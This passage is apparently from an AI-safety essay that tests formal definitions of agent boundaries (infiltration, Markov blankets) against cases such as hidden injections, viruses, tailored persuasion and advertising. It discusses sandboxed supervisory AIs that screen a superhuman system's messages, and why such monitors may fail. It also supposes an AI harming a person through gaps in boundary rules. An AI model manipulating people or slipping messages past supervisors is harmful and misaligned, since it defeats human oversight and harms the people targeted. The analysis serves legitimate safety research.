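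Critch's condition separates the surgery from both injections given to a sleeping person, and Lakin's distinction separates the saline from the poison, so the two work better together than either does alone. But requiring both would forbid the lethal injection that the patient requested, which some countries allow, and would still permit the robbery.

### Complete control with zero infiltration

Infiltration is conditional on P, so it excludes any influence carried by perception, such as the robber's threat. In the intact four-bit world, an intruder who sets the environment to 0 at every step also sets P to 0 from the next step on, the viscera from the step after that, and the actions one step later. The intruder then controls the whole system, yet infiltration is zero at every step. A hole that is open one time in ten causes 0.052 bits of infiltration, even though an intruder who uses only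 that hole can shift the probability of any outcome by at most 0.1 per step.

The intruder can also kill the system this way. Suppose the viscera contain a counter, and the system dies if its receptors register 0 for 20 steps in a row. If a fresh coin toss sets the pond's state at each step, this takes about 2.1 million steps on average, but an intruder who controls the pond can do it in 20. The counter and the receptors together predict the death exactly, so infiltration is zero even at the step when the system dies. Similarly, flashing light can trigger a seizure in people with photosensitive epilepsy, although it enters through the eyes like any other light.

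Under Dalrymple's definition, the 20 zeros would pierce the boundary, because they lie far outside the operating conditions of a receptor in an ordinary pond. He gives certain superstimuli, signals more intense than anything the senses normally receive, as another example of piercing. But the definition only covers unusual signals. If the system died after two zeros in a row, a random pond would produce the lethal pattern after six steps on average, and the pattern would not be unusual.

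An intruder can even use P to hide an injection. Suppose they always announce exactly which injection they are about to give, and then always give it. The announcement is part of P, so P already predicts the change in the viscera, and the contents of the syringe add no information. Infiltration is therefore zero, although the needle goes straight through the skin. The interventional flow still detects the injection, because imposing a different announcement wouldn't change what is in the syringe. It doesn't detect the 20 zeros, because they act only through P.

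### Viruses that the cell lets in

In the thread under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a commenter asks whether a virus that infects a cell violates its boundary. Cells generally take viruses in without the membrane tearing, often because a protein on the virus fits a receptor that the cell uses for something else. The commenter then asks whether taking in nutrients is also a violation, and can't say how the two cases differ without referring to preferences.

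Some viruses do cause infiltration, but for a reason unrelated to disease. Suppose one kind of receptor takes in whatever binds to it, P records only that something has bound, and the viscera are fed or infected depending on what it was.

| What binds to the receptor | Infiltration per binding | Bindings that infect the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Always sugar | 0 | None |
| Sugar 99 times in 100, otherwise the virus | 0.081 bits | 1 in 100 |
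| The virus 99 times in 100, otherwise sugar | 0.081 bits | 99 in 100 |
| Always the virus | 0 | All |

Infiltration here measures how much the receptor fails to distinguish between the things it binds. It is positive when the receptor binds sugar and virus in the same way and both occur. It is zero when only the virus occurs, since the binding then predicts the infection perfectly. A receptor that took in two equally good sugars without distinguishing them would also cause infiltration, of up to one bit per binding.

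Whether a crossing counts as infiltration also depends on the size of the system. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin counts airborne viruses as leakage into a person. Such a virus enters without passing through any of the person's senses, so it counts as infiltration. But it enters a cell in the person's throat through one of the cell's own receptors, so for the cell, the same infection may count as ordinary perception.

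### Advertising and persuasion

The commenter whose test cases Dalrymple answered also asked about two cases involving advertising. In the first, someone offers a person a bad trade, knowing the person will accept it because of an advertisement they just saw. In the second, the one offering the trade also showed the person the advertisement.

Dalrymple says the trade by itself is "definitely not" a violation, because it only exploits the person's existing tendencies and nobody has corrupted them for the purpose. He answers "maybe" for the case where the trader also showed the advertisement. If a model of typical human interactions predicts the advertisement's effect on the person's decisions well, there is no violation. An unprecedented superstimulus would be a violation. But he adds that existing advertising is "pretty bad", and calls this a weak point of the whole concept.

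The weakness is not limited to unprecedented advertisements. Suppose the model gives an ordinary advertisement a 5% chance of making a viewer buy. An advertisement that works on half its viewers adds 1.2 bits of prediction error per viewer, which is easy to notice. One that works on 6% adds a negligible 0.0014 bits per viewer, but if a hundred million people see it, a million more of them buy than after an ordinary advertisement.

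A skilled persuader doesn't need an unusual message. Suppose each of 100 ordinary messages has a 5% chance of working on a given person, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 99.4%, so a persuader who knows the person well enough to pick the right one will almost always succeed. This success adds about 4.2 bits of error relative to a model of a typical person, but none relative to a decision rule fitted to this person, because that rule already includes the fact that the message works on them.

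In this example, the persuader's advantage comes entirely from knowing the person's inner state. A persuader who picked messages at random would succeed 5% of the time. Limits on exfiltration therefore protect people from tailored persuasion better than limits on infiltration do, which is a reason to treat exfiltration as more than a privacy issue. The protection is only partial, because people reveal much of their inner state through their actions, which Critch's definition permits.

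Dalrymple concludes that psychological harm needs its own criteria and mentions two. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Sandboxed supervisory AIs of roughly human ability would check each action the superhuman system proposed and could reject any they could interpret as a message with non-trivial meaning. This rule does at least apply to P, where the harm enters. But it also forbids useful messages, such as a fire warning, and it relies on the supervisors to recognise messages from a system more capable than they are.

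Another participant replied that such a ban is probably not an option, because companies and countries already use AI systems against one another in economic competition, and advertisers have a direct incentive to violate boundaries. This participant wanted the theory to help protect people from anyone who violates their boundaries, not only to keep one AI system from doing so.

Dalrymple also suggests using a criterion for deception proposed by a writer known as Mariven. Applying it requires modeling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which Dalrymple says is certainly not completely accurate. A test for deception would presumably also miss an advertisement that exploits a habit without saying anything false. Dalrymple asks for more work on the problem and for other approaches.

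### Does it help to close the other routes?

A commenter on Lakin's post about Markov blankets objects more generally that it "doesn't help very much" to know that attackers can hijack you only through the attack surface and not through a side-channel you have overlooked. In security, the attack surface is everything through which an attacker can send input to a system, which here means P.

Sealing the other routes into a system doesn't remove the danger from inputs that arrive through its receptors, but it leaves only one place to check for harmful inputs. The system that dies after 20 zeros could survive if a filter on its receptors changed every twentieth consecutive 0 to a 1. If the boundary had a hole, an intruder could bypass the filter by sending the zeros through the hole. For people, the checking is the hard part, since nobody has a list of the sights and sentences that can harm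 a human mind.

The commenter also describes a harm that no filter would stop, in which the inside harms itself by thinking about the environment. The simplest example is running a Trojan, a harmful program that looks harmless, on one's own computer. In the more general case, a mind invents its own Trojan from clues and guesses, although nothing recognisable as one ever came in. The central example is a mind that builds a detailed model of a malicious environment to understand it. If the model can do enough computing of its own and the mind hasn't secured it, the model could take over the mind from inside.

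Infiltration is zero in this case, and P may contain nothing suspicious. The data processing inequality still holds, so the mind can't learn more about the environment than P contains. But a harmful computation needn't contain much information about the environment. A computer that runs every possible program in order of length, each for a limited time, will eventually run a harmful one without receiving any input.

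Lakin agreed with the objection to relying on the attack surface and hoped that a later proposal of his would address it. The commenter had also said that harm from one's own reasoning would be more the defender's own fault. Lakin replied that the defender is also the only one who can reliably take responsibility for preventing it. The commenter answered that this may demand too much when the environment is superintelligent and doesn't filter its messages for safety. Humans don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out vulnerabilities, the commenter argued, so the only responsible course might be to go "completely blind" for a very long time.

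The commenter had already suggested a similar idea, living inside a sealed computation that contains only safe things until one is ready to take input. Infiltration into such a computation would be zero, but the agent inside couldn't perceive anything outside it. The agent would also still depend on someone outside being at least slightly kind and keeping the computer running.

### Too narrow or too wide

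Another commenter in the thread about safety suspects that any definition of a membrane has at least one of two problems. Either it is easy to describe a way to torture or destroy the agent without piercing the membrane, or the definition becomes unworkable once similar agents all have similar membranes.

A boundary drawn at the skin fails in the former way, since an attacker can isolate a person or kill their family without touching that person. A participant in the same thread gives a starker case. Bob wants to hurt Steve and remembers him well, so he has an AI create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, but never tells Steve. Nothing crosses Steve's boundary in either direction, and no prediction about his inside changes. The participant doubts that patching such gaps would help against an AI that wants to hurt Steve, since it would find gaps that no human had thought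 of. They think it is better to build an AI that doesn't want to hurt him, by giving each person real influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

If the boundary instead includes everything a person cares about, a river that ten thousand people care about becomes part of the viscera of each of them. When one of them swims in it on a sudden whim, the swimmer changes the inside of the other 9,999 by a route that bypasses their senses. The commenter who posed the dilemma expects that people would then have to pierce one another's membranes all the time, and that the theory would reduce to one of implied consent, in which the membrane has no role.

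Another conjecture in the thread is that someone will be able to prove a version of the following claim. A rule that refers only to the state of the membrane, and ignores what is inside, would probably either let adversaries damage the inside or constrain the membrane so tightly that the rule itself does damage. "Damage" here means moving towards states that the inside disprefers. For example, the vaccine and the poison are injected through the same hole in the same skin, so a rule about the skin alone must permit both or forbid both.

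The commenter who posed the dilemma concludes that no reasonably precise definition can both be useful for analysis and come close to guaranteeing safety. The proponents never claimed a near-guarantee, since Lakin claims only that boundaries capture a good part of safety, and Dalrymple adds separate rules for food and water. A boundary at the skin is useful if it forbids stabbing and leaves advertising to other rules. But it also needs to let the surgeon through, so a protector has to know what the patient wants.

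One reply in the thread accepts this. Its writer thinks the rules about which interactions a being finds acceptable have to be derived from the being itself, and compares this to an immune system. The writer also doubts that anyone can avoid working out what people would want on reflection, and sees boundaries as a necessary part of that calculation. Critch had hoped to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.
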